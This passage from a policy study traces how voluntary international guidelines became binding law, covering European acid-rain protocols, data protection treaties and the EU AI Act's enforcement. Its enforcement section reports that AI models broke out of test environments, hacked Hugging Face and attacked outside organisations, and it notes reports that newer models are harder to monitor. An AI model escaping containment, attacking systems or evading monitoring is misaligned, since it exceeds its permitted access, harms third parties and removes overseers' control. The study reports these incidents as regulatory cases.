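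Britain, Poland and the United States did not join the protocol. William Waldegrave, a British environment minister, said in Hansard that it took no account of the large cuts Britain had made before 1980. He also objected to the investment needed to guarantee the required cut by 1993. Britain aimed for a 30 per cent cut by the end of the 1990s, but this was a policy it could change. Britain also had less to gain from its own cuts than West Germany did, because the wind carried much of the British sulphur out to sea and towards Scandinavia.

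### Targets based on what ecosystems can bear

Britain's complaint about the baseline was fair. A flat percentage cut treats a country that has already cleaned up its power stations the same as one that has not started. It also doesn't depend on where the sulphur lands, even though limestone soils can neutralise much more acid than the thin soils over granite that are common in Scandinavia.

The 1994 Oslo Protocol therefore used critical loads, meaning the amount of pollution an ecosystem can absorb without lasting harm. Modellers estimated how each country's emissions affected different ecosystems and looked for the cheapest set of national cuts that would reduce the damage. Each country then accepted its own emission ceilings for 2000, 2005 and 2010. In the preamble, reproduced in Lexaris' *Protocol to the 1979 convention on long-range transboundary air pollution*, the parties acknowledged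 the measures many countries had already taken. Britain, Greece, Ireland and Poland, which had not signed at Helsinki, signed at Oslo.

In 1999 governments extended this approach in the Gothenburg Protocol, which set limits for sulphur, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds (vapours from sources such as paint and fuel). The protocol took effect in 2005, and in 2012 its parties agreed new percentage cuts for 2020. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission asks EU Council for authorisation to renegotiate protocol*, those amendments took effect only in October 2019, a few months before the cuts were due.

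For EU members the delay mattered less, because a directive had already written the same commitments into EU law in 2016. The European Commission can take a government that misses them to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines. The wider convention relies on reviews by other governments. In 2008, for example, its Executive Body issued a decision on Norway's compliance with an earlier protocol on volatile organic compounds, according to UNECE. Norway was reviewed even though it had been one of the main victims of acid rain.

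Ammonia, which comes mostly from farms, has been harder to cut than sulphur. Four EU members still have to cut it further to meet their current commitments, while 25 of the 27 already meet the stricter sulphur dioxide commitments for 2030, according to the European Environment Agency's *Most EU Member States on track*. Governments are now revising the Gothenburg Protocol, and AirClim, in *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision*, does not expect an agreement before the end of 2027. In those talks Britain has argued that the technical annex on farming should be voluntary guidance, so the revision could weaken a binding text.

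### Did the protocols cut emissions?

The countries in the Helsinki Protocol had together cut their sulphur emissions by more than half by 1993. Sulphur oxide emissions in today's EU fell by 86 per cent between 2005 and 2024, according to the European Environment Agency's *European Union emission inventory report 1990‑2024* (2026). These falls do not show that the protocols worked, because a government that already plans to close its coal plants can sign without changing its plans.

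Some early studies concluded that the Helsinki Protocol had cut emissions further than governments would otherwise have done. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, objected that countries choose whether to ratify, and those that do may already differ from the rest. They studied 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994, tried to correct for this, and found that ratifiers had made significant cuts but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect.

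Aakvik and Tjøtta used a longer record, covering 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. Using difference-in-differences, they compared the change in emissions among ratifiers with the change among other countries over the same years, while allowing each country its own underlying growth rate. To test whether chance could explain the result, they randomly assigned 1,000 sets of placebo protocols to countries and ran the same calculation on each. Their 2007 paper estimated that the Helsinki Protocol cut emissions by about 3 per cent a year and the Oslo Protocol by about 4 per cent. The 2011 version found no significant effect from either. Isaksen traces this mainly to how the later version handled each country's trend. If a treaty lowers emissions gradually, a trend fitted to the whole period can absorb the effect. But ignoring trends can make a decline that was already under way look like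 an effect of the treaty.

Isaksen tried to avoid both errors by building a "synthetic control" for each ratifying country. This is a weighted average of countries that did not ratify, with weights that add up to one and that make the average follow the real country's emissions as closely as possible before the treaty. The estimated effect in any later year is the gap between the two:

effect = emissions of the ratifying country − Σ (weight of country j × emissions of country j)

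The data were global and ran from 1970 to 2008, so the comparison could include countries far from Europe. With 1980 as the starting year, Isaksen found that sulphur emissions in ratifying countries were 23 per cent below the synthetic control after five years and 22 per cent below it after ten. With 1987 as the starting year, when the protocol took effect, the estimate was small and statistically insignificant. Isaksen (2020) published the work in a journal under the same title and again concluded that the protocols had cut emissions.

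The whole gap opened between 1980 and 1985 and had stopped growing by the time governments signed the protocol. Isaksen attributes this to governments acting in anticipation, since the 1979 convention was mainly about sulphur, but also mentions that countries whose emissions were already falling may have been more willing to ratify. Anticipation is an unlikely explanation for the first few years, because the parties did not settle on the 1980 baseline until 1983 or the 30 per cent figure until 1984. France, meanwhile, was replacing oil and coal power stations with nuclear ones for reasons that had little to do with acid rain, and a synthetic control matched to the 1970s would not account for this change.

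The study is therefore decent evidence that something made the ratifying countries differ from the others after 1979, and the convention may have been part of it. It is not evidence that turning the pledge into law produced further cuts. The law may have stopped governments from abandoning their plans, but this method cannot show that. Isaksen also left out Germany and most of the former communist countries because of the upheaval after 1989, so the sulphur estimate rests on only twelve ratifying countries.

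The evidence is better for nitrogen oxides. The 1988 Sofia Protocol required most parties only to return their emissions to 1987 levels by the end of 1994. With 1987 as the starting year, Isaksen found emissions 11 per cent below the control after five years and 18 per cent below after ten. These results are close to an earlier difference-in-differences estimate of about 2 per cent a year.

One study found that the Oslo targets were very close to a model's estimate of what each country would have done purely in its own interest. This may have been necessary to bring in Britain and Poland, because targets that suit each country's circumstances are easier to accept but also more likely to match its existing plans.

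### Why the haze treaty did not follow

Singapore can often see which plantation is burning, whereas European governments could not trace sulphur to a particular source. But Europe could set a numerical target, because a power station's sulphur emissions depend mainly on its fuel and filters. Officials can therefore calculate a national total and promise to cut it by 30 per cent. Peat fires depend on rainfall, so a cut measured against a bad year such as 1997 would mean little if the next year was wet. ASEAN's members could still have set limits averaged over several years. Joint measurement does not lead to a treaty by itself. Northeast Asian governments run a shared network to monitor acid deposition, but Ryu and Lee find no binding agreement on air pollution there.

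**Source states that were also victims.** West Germany began supporting emission controls when it feared for its own forests, while Britain, which suffered less, held out. Indonesia was not an early supporter of the haze treaty, even though its own people breathe the worst of the smoke. Domestic harm seems to change a government's position only when the people affected have political influence. German forests had owners, visitors and voters who cared about them, and the Green Party entered the West German parliament in 1983. In Indonesia, plantation companies had more influence over ratification than the villagers downwind.

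The number and type of pollution sources probably mattered more than wealth. Filters for power stations were expensive and most of the club's members were rich, but the United States and Britain were also rich and refused to join. A European government could cut much of its sulphur emissions by regulating a limited number of large plants, some of which it owned. To reduce its haze, Indonesia would have to control thousands of fires on land whose ownership is often unclear.

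**Side payments.** Neither the 1979 convention nor the Helsinki Protocol offered polluters money to make cuts. Members shared the cost of EMEP, but each paid for its own filters. In the 1990s Norway set aside money to modernise a Russian nickel smelter near its border, but the modernisation stalled, and the owner closed the smelter in 2020. Payments from richer neighbours such as Singapore might matter more for haze, but ASEAN's haze fund has always been too small to test this.

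Like Britain, the United States changed its own environmental policy before making an international commitment. Ryu and Lee report that these changes opened the way to an air quality agreement with Canada in 1991, after years of disagreement. The agreement has long-term targets and joint monitoring but no strict enforcement.

### Data protection: from resolutions to a convention

In data protection, too, national laws came before the treaty. The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970, and Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted two non-binding resolutions on computerised records, one on companies in 1973 and one on public bodies in 1974. They recommended principles such as keeping data accurate, collecting it fairly and telling people what was held about them. By the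 end of 1978, West Germany, France, Norway, Denmark and Austria also had data protection laws.

A company could avoid these laws by sending its records to a computer in a country without one, so some governments restricted exports of personal data. Swedish organisations needed a licence from the national regulator to export it. Businesses feared that bans would differ from country to country, and governments with data protection laws wanted to be sure that data would have similar protection abroad.

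The Council of Europe turned the principles of the resolutions into treaty duties with Convention 108. The convention opened for signature in January 1981 and took effect in October 1985, after five ratifications. A country had to put the principles into its own law before joining. In return, other parties could not normally block data flows to it on privacy grounds alone.

Britain passed a data protection law in 1984, largely because British firms feared losing access to data from countries that already had one. A government committee had recommended a law in 1978, but ministers did not act on it for several years. Britain ratified the convention in 1987. Italy still had no law in 1989, when the French regulator refused to let Fiat's French subsidiary send staff records to Turin until the company promised in a contract to protect them. Italy passed a law in 1996.

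In 1980 the OECD, whose members include the United States and Japan, adopted guidelines with principles very similar to those of Convention 108, and they are still voluntary. The United States had no general privacy law for companies and did not want one. Because the two texts were so similar, the difference in outcome must come mostly from the governments behind them. Most of the countries leading Convention 108 were promising to do what their parliaments had already decided, and they could make things difficult for countries that did not join.

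The convention itself was weakly enforced. Spain ratified it in 1984 but had no data protection law until 1992, and no body under the convention could rule this a breach. The European Court of Human Rights has used Convention 108 since the 1990s to interpret the right to private life, so here too a general human rights court gave a specialised text some force.

### Regulators and fines

Real enforcement came from the EU. In 1981 the European Commission urged member states to ratify Convention 108, but when it proposed a binding directive in 1990, five of the twelve members still had no general data protection law. The directive, adopted in 1995, built on the convention's principles and required every member to have an independent regulator. It also restricted transfers to non-EU countries without adequate protection, much as member governments had earlier threatened to block data flows to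 one another.

The General Data Protection Regulation replaced the directive in 2018 and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In 2023, fifty years after the first resolution, Ireland's regulator fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

| | 1979 air pollution convention | 1985 Helsinki Protocol | Convention 108 | EU data protection law |
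|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it legally binding? | Yes, on states | Yes, on states that ratify | Yes, on states that ratify | Yes, on governments and companies |
| Is it in force for those who matter most? | Yes | No; Britain, Poland and the United States stayed out | In Europe, yes; not for the United States | Yes, and it reaches many foreign companies |
| Is the duty precise enough to break? | Barely | Yes, a percentage and a deadline | Partly | Yes |
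| Can a third party rule on a breach? | No | No, although EMEP can check the figures | Not under the convention itself | Yes, regulators and courts |
| Has a breach cost anyone anything? | No | No known cost | No known cost | Yes, fines of up to €1.2 billion |

Convention 108 has hardened much more slowly than the EU law that grew out of it. In 2018 the Council of Europe opened for signature an amending protocol that would strengthen the convention's duties and let a committee assess whether parties meet them. The protocol needed 38 ratifications to take effect and still lacked them at the start of 2025. Most governments that had not ratified it were under no pressure to hurry, since EU members already had stricter rules and countries outside the EU were more concerned about whether the EU would accept their laws.

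## Europe: from AI ethics guidelines to AI law

The EU has moved much faster on artificial intelligence than European governments did on data protection. An expert group published voluntary ethics guidelines in April 2019, and a binding regulation took effect in August 2024. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine the companies that develop the most capable models.

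### Guidelines without red lines

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society. They released draft guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The guidelines were not binding, but developers could check their own systems against a list of questions, which the group revised after a pilot and published in July 2020.

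Members of the group had argued over whether to include "red lines", or uses of AI that nobody should allow. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, wanted them to cover autonomous weapons, government scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. In slides for an event at the European Parliament that March, Metzinger (2019) reported that no non-negotiable red lines were left. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* quotes another member, Ursula Pachl, who said that the head of Digitaleurope, a technology lobby group, had made sure the term disappeared. A section on the long-term risks of highly intelligent systems was also cut. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger was not proud of the compromise but called it the best text in the world on the subject.

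### From white paper to statute

Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, as a candidate for president of the European Commission. In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper for consultation that suggested binding rules for high-risk uses and voluntary labels for the rest. Two ethicists from the expert group complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts, according to *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* in Tagesspiegel Background.

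When the Commission proposed a regulation on 21 April 2021, it wrote that it had derived the minimum requirements from the guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had piloted. This is unusually direct evidence that a voluntary text shaped a binding one. But three months after the guidelines appeared, von der Leyen had already promised a law, so the guidelines seem to have supplied the law's contents more than the reason for passing it.

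Parliament and the Council of member-state ministers agreed on a text in December 2023, and the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state without ratification, so no government could hold up the Act by signing but not ratifying it, as Indonesia did with the haze treaty.

### What became law, and what did not

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, sets detailed requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and leaves most others alone. Three of the 2019 requirements show how the wording became stricter.

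The guidelines said that people should be able to oversee AI systems. Article 14 of the AI Act makes this a design requirement for high-risk systems. A human overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

The guidelines asked that people know when they are dealing with AI. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that users know this, unless it is obvious, and requires those who make deepfakes with AI to disclose them. These rules started to apply on 2 August 2026.

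Part of the accountability requirement became Article 27, which requires public bodies and some companies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it and to send the results to a regulator. This is more demanding than the 2020 checklist, which developers filled in for themselves.

Of the guidelines' requirements, societal and environmental well-being has the weakest legal force in the Act. Article 95 leaves environmental sustainability mainly to voluntary codes of conduct, although developers of general-purpose models must document their energy use. Most of the Act's detailed duties apply only to high-risk systems, whereas the guidelines covered all AI.

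Some of the red lines that lobbyists kept out of the non-binding guidelines later became law. Article 5 of the AI Act bans social scoring, which Metzinger had wanted to rule out in 2019. The Act does not cover military AI, so autonomous weapons remain outside it, and it treats loss of control as a risk that developers must manage.

### Rules for the most capable models

The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while governments and Parliament were still working on their positions. Governments had already drafted some provisions on general-purpose AI but left the details for later. In June 2023 Parliament voted for specific duties on developers of these models.

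France, Germany and Italy resisted, proposing in November 2023 that developers follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They could not block the law by themselves, because a blocking minority in the Council needs at least four countries, but they were large enough to influence the bargaining. Negotiators settled on binding duties, with a voluntary code as one way to meet them.

Under Article 53, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 55, developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must report serious incidents, protect the models from theft, and assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical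 and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among those risks.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, which makes the rule easy to apply. But the amount of computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so a developer may contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

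The duty to reduce risk is much vaguer than the threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to spell out what the duty requires. Independent experts drafted it with companies and campaigners, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late (Jackson 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*). Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

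Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. The European Commission's list later had 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, and no Chinese laboratories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025).

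Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the Code. Article 55, reproduced in EduVerse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires non-signatories to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. The main benefit of signing is predictability. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Unlike the usual order in ASEAN, the law came first here, and the voluntary Code explains how to comply with it.

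### The first months of enforcement

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, though models already on the market at that point have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, gain access to models for testing, order developers to reduce risks and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the practices that Article 5 bans, the maximum is €35 million or 7 per cent.

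The AI Office faced a difficult case almost at once. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said its own models had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026).

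The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office had been very cooperative until then. More than thirty companies received requests, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act was no longer "just a set of rules on paper". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that Regnier also mentioned the power to recall models, which the Commission had not previously raised in connection with a specific incident.

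In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson quoted by Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, said the Commission had so far only requested information. By 6 December the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or a fine under these rules.

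The companies may have a good defence, because both incidents happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models that developers use for research before placing them on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers these incidents at all.

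The Commission can answer with Article 55, which covers risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. That argument is stronger if the model was already on the market when it escaped. Otherwise, the Commission would probably have to argue that the escape showed the company had poorly assessed the risks of the models it did sell. The question matters well beyond the two cases because, if developers owe no duties until release, the Act would not cover a dangerous model that a company used only internally.

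Capacity is the other constraint. In 2026 Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030. Sixty independent experts advise the Office, but they do not replace staff who can test a model. In an open letter to EU leaders, Pour Demain and other groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the means to check those declarations. Self-reporting by ASEAN's members has the same weakness, although the AI Office has the legal power to investigate.

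### Postponed and softened duties

The rules on general-purpose models took effect on schedule, but much of the rest of the Act did not. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI. That November it proposed changes to the Act itself, which Parliament and the Council adopted on 8 July 2026.

The main rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment, which the EU published nine days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission. The rules on human oversight and rights assessments will therefore become binding more than eight years after the guidelines.

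*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the delay by citing late technical standards and slow national preparations. This justification has some merit. Companies can hardly prove that their systems meet unfinished standards, and by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

Some changes cut the law's substance to reduce costs for business, rather than because standards were late. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now need only take measures to support their learning. The amendment also simplified registration for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk, and gave medium-sized companies some of the relief meant for small ones.

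Parliament and the Council tightened the Act in other places. From 2 December 2026, they banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. They also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for more systems built on general-purpose models, and left its powers over the models themselves intact. Together, the changes suggest that the EU retreated on ordinary business uses of AI but not on the most capable models. The EU also took only about eight months to loosen duties it had spent three years negotiating, which shows a weakness of majority lawmaking.

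### The Council of Europe's weaker convention

The Council of Europe, which produced Convention 108 on data protection, negotiated its own AI treaty in the same years. It opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed that day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025.

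Parties to the convention must make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must adopt measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability, provide remedies when the use of AI violates people's rights, and have a process for assessing and reducing risks. The convention sets no threshold for powerful models and no fines, and leaves most of the detail to each government.

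The convention has wide exceptions. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law. It does not cover national defence. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government may either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The United States, home to most of the leading developers, had pressed for flexibility on the private sector.

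The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, and takes effect about three months after the fifth. By mid-2025 no signatory had ratified it. Even in force, it would have no court of its own. Parties would report to a conference of all the parties and settle disputes by negotiation. EU members would gain few new duties, because the EU intends to carry out the convention through the AI Act. In data protection, by contrast, the treaty came before the EU law.

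| | 2019 guidelines | AI Act: high-risk systems | AI Act: general-purpose models | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it legally binding? | No | Yes, on companies and public bodies | Yes, on developers | Only once in force |
| Is it in force for those who matter most? | Not applicable | Mostly not until December 2027 | Yes, for developers that offer models in the EU | No, as of mid-2025 |
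| Is the duty precise enough to break? | No | Mostly | On documents, yes; on reducing risk, partly | Barely |
| Can a third party rule on a breach? | No | Yes, regulators and courts, once the rules apply | Yes, the Commission, subject to the EU's Court of Justice | No |
| Has a breach cost anyone anything? | No | Not applicable yet | No fines by 6 December 2026 | No |

### Why the EU could do it

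The Commission proposed the AI Act nineteen months before ChatGPT was released, so the EU would probably have passed one anyway, with weaker rules for general-purpose models or none. ChatGPT's release probably explains why Parliament could insist on binding duties for developers when three of the EU's largest governments preferred codes of conduct.

Comparing the AI Act with the Council of Europe's AI treaty helps to separate ChatGPT's influence from that of the EU's institutions. The treaty's negotiators were also working after ChatGPT's release, and every EU member belongs to the Council of Europe, but they produced a much weaker text. They had to keep the United States and other reluctant governments interested, while the EU's legislature could decide by majority. All 27 EU governments eventually endorsed the AI Act, but they had bargained knowing that no single government could block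 it.

The Act affects developers outside Europe because many want to sell in the EU. A developer in California must follow the Act if it offers a model there, and most of the leading American developers signed the Code despite their own government's criticism. Withdrawing from Europe would have meant giving up a market of about 450 million people. The Commission can sue a member state in the Court of Justice for failing to appoint a regulator, and a company can ask the court to cancel a fine.

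The EU already had these institutions and had long used them to regulate product safety and data protection. The Commission also had a practical reason to act early, because separate national AI laws would have left companies facing up to 27 sets of rules. Article 114 of the EU's treaty lets it legislate to prevent such barriers to trade. ASEAN's digital economy agreement grew out of a similar complaint about incompatible national rules, but member states had to negotiate a treaty because ASEAN has no legislature.

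## What decided whether guidelines hardened

The table compares the dates of fifteen of the cases, as of early December 2026. Brackets after a signing date show the years since the first voluntary text, and brackets in the next two columns show the years since signing. The table omits ASEAN's 2025 environmental declaration because it is only a year old.

| Case | First voluntary text | Binding text signed or adopted | In force | State that mattered most | Third-party ruling | Cost imposed |
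|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haze (ASEAN) | 1990 | 2002 (12) | 2003 (1) | Indonesia, 2015 (13) | No | No |
| Trafficking (ASEAN) | 1997 | 2015 (18) | 2017 (2) | Last of ten members, 2020 (5) | No | No |
| Migrant workers (ASEAN) | 2007 | None | – | – | No | No |
| Human rights (ASEAN) | 2012 | None | – | – | No | No |
| Cybersecurity (ASEAN) | 2018 | None | – | – | No | No |
| Digital trade (ASEAN) | 2016 | 2026 (10) | Expected 2027 | Not yet | No | No |
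| Nuclear weapons (ASEAN) | 1971 | 1995 (24) | 1997 (2) | No nuclear power has joined | No | No |
| South China Sea (ASEAN and China) | 2002 | None | – | – | Only under UNCLOS | No formal cost |
| Displacement (Africa) | 1998 | 2009 (11) | 2012 (3) | Sudan has not joined | Only under the African Charter | None under the convention |
| Cybersecurity (Africa) | 2009 | 2014 (5) | 2023 (9) | Nigeria has not ratified | No | No |
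| Human rights (Americas) | 1948 | 1969 (21) | 1978 (9) | United States has not ratified | Yes | Compensation |
| Environmental rights (Latin America) | 2012 | 2018 (6) | 2021 (3) | Brazil has not ratified | Yes, in national courts | Port project halted |
| Sulphur (Europe) | 1984 | 1985 (1) | 1987 (2) | Britain did not join | No | No |
| Data protection (Europe) | 1973 | 1981 (8) | 1985 (4) | Britain, 1987 (6) | Yes, mainly under EU law | Fines under EU law |
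| AI (EU) | 2019 | 2024 (5) | 2024 (0) | All members at once | No | No |

Some of these starting dates are judgement calls. Counting from the 1995 plan instead of the 1990 accord would shorten the wait for a treaty on haze from twelve years to seven. Counting from the 2004 declaration would shorten the wait for one on trafficking from eighteen years to eleven.

Eleven of the fifteen voluntary texts led to a binding one, after a median of ten years. The ten treaties and laws already in force then took effect fairly quickly, after a median of two and a half years. Bringing in the most important state was harder. Indonesia took thirteen years to join the haze treaty, and in six other cases the most important state, or group of states, is still outside.

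Penalties are rarer, appearing in only three rows. Each time, a body with much wider responsibilities imposed them: the Inter-American Court, Mexico's highest court and Europe's data regulators. ASEAN's one clear penalty, keeping Myanmar's generals out of its summits, was for ignoring a voluntary plan. Koremenos (2011) treats the absence of a punishment clause as part of an agreement's design. Governments that leave out such a clause can still punish one another informally, and outsiders may not notice, so the last column may miss some penalties.

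### Three views of soft law

Many lawyers see soft law as a step towards hard law. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) summarises three routes described by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who helped to devise the scale of obligation, precision and delegation. Governments can sign a general framework treaty and add detail later, as Europe did with acid rain. A few willing states can make an agreement that others join. Or governments can start with a voluntary text and make it binding, as African governments did with the principles on displacement. Governments can stop partway along any of these routes. The parties to the haze treaty, for example, have not written any of the protocols it allows for. Abbott and Snidal accept this, since they think states often prefer soft law for its own sake.

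Shaffer and Pollack expect soft law to harden step by step mainly where powerful states agree and have little conflict over who bears the costs. Legal scholars often model cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides want the same deal but each fears that the other will cheat. Monitoring and penalties can solve that problem, but they help much less when governments want different deals. This happened over migrant workers, where sending countries wanted duties that receiving countries would have to pay for.

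On another view, governments choose soft law to avoid the costs of hard law. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, start from a puzzle. General Motors would be unlikely to rely on unenforceable contracts with its main suppliers, yet governments make important agreements of this kind all the time. One of their explanations is that punishment between states destroys value. A domestic court can make the party that broke a contract pay the other, but a state that loses its reputation or faces retaliation suffers a loss that nobody else gains. In symbols, the joint value of making a rule binding is roughly:

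(p_soft − p_hard) × H − (p_hard × S_hard − p_soft × S_soft)

Here p is the chance of a breach, H is the joint harm from the breach itself, and S is the joint loss from punishing it. Suppose a breach does 100 units of harm, and punishing it causes a joint loss of 10 units under soft law and 80 under hard law. If hard law cuts the chance of a breach from 30 to 20 per cent, it prevents 10 units of harm but adds 13 units of losses from punishment, so soft law is better. If it cuts the chance to 10 per cent, it prevents 20 units of harm and adds only 5 units of losses, so hard law is better. Soft law therefore suits problems that the threat of punishment would do little to reduce. Peat fires in a drought may partly fit that description.

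Guzman and Meyer assume, however, that governments reach the deal that is best for them jointly, with one side compensating the other if necessary. ASEAN's members never offered Indonesia anything close to the cost of controlling its fires. Without such compensation, a text may be soft simply because the government that would have to change refused anything stronger.

Soft law can also be useful when governments expect a rule to need changing and want one of them to be able to lead the change, and it can be enough when everyone gains from following the same standard. None of these reasons implies bad faith, but Shaffer and Pollack also describe governments that promote soft law to weaken hard law they dislike. Their main example is the US–EU dispute over genetically modified food. China used the 2002 Declaration on the South China Sea similarly when it tried to keep the Philippines' case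 out of arbitration.

A third group of scholars thinks legal form matters less than interests, monitoring and power, though they disagree among themselves about enforcement. Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and others found that states mostly keep their treaties even without penalties. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, weak capacity or social and economic change. They recommended monitoring, technical help and better ways to settle disputes.

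Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties but doubt that this means much. They compare treaties to a school orchestra that rehearses less and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. The important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and can punish cheating by raising tariffs again. A threat to do so for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even a threat of permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut deeper than about 37 per cent.

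Their best evidence comes from trade and the EU, where governments strengthened enforcement as they made deeper commitments. Before the WTO, for example, a government that lost a trade case could block the ruling. They admit that the nuclear arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with little enforcement, but think the Soviet collapse makes those cuts look deeper than they were.

Most of the treaties in the table fit the orchestra comparison. ASEAN's trafficking convention, the nuclear-free zone and much of the Kampala Convention repeated duties that governments had already accepted. The European protocol on nitrogen oxides is a partial exception, since Isaksen found real cuts followed it without penalties.

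### Testing the triggers

Disasters mostly affected timing. The 1997 fires led to a voluntary plan within months and a treaty five years later, and the 2013 haze led Singapore to pass its haze law the next year. The mass graves found in Malaysia probably hurried a trafficking convention that officials were already working towards, much as ChatGPT strengthened an AI law that was already in progress. Huck links the nuclear-free zone partly to outrage over French nuclear tests in the South Pacific. But the fires of 2015 and 2019 produced only roadmaps, and ransomware has not produced an ASEAN treaty. Rules on data protection and digital trade became binding without a disaster. Abdul Aziz and Dehousse found that ASEAN's broader move towards law began before the financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, which many people regard as a turning point.

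A global text helped when governments had already accepted it. The UN protocol on trafficking and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave ASEAN's members both the wording and most of the duties. The UN convention on migrant workers did not help, because only two ASEAN members had ratified it. UNCLOS has not led to a code for the South China Sea, because the parties disagree about what it allows. A global text can also draw governments away from a regional one, as the Budapest Convention and the new UN cybercrime convention seem to have done with the Malabo Convention.

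National laws had a similar effect. Convention 108 on data protection followed laws in several European countries, whereas ASEAN's members dropped a binding environmental text partly because some national laws did not meet its requirements. But differences between national laws can also slow ratification, as they did for the Malabo Convention, because many African countries already had laws on parts of its subject matter. At least six ASEAN members have binding rules on critical infrastructure but have not agreed on a regional treaty.

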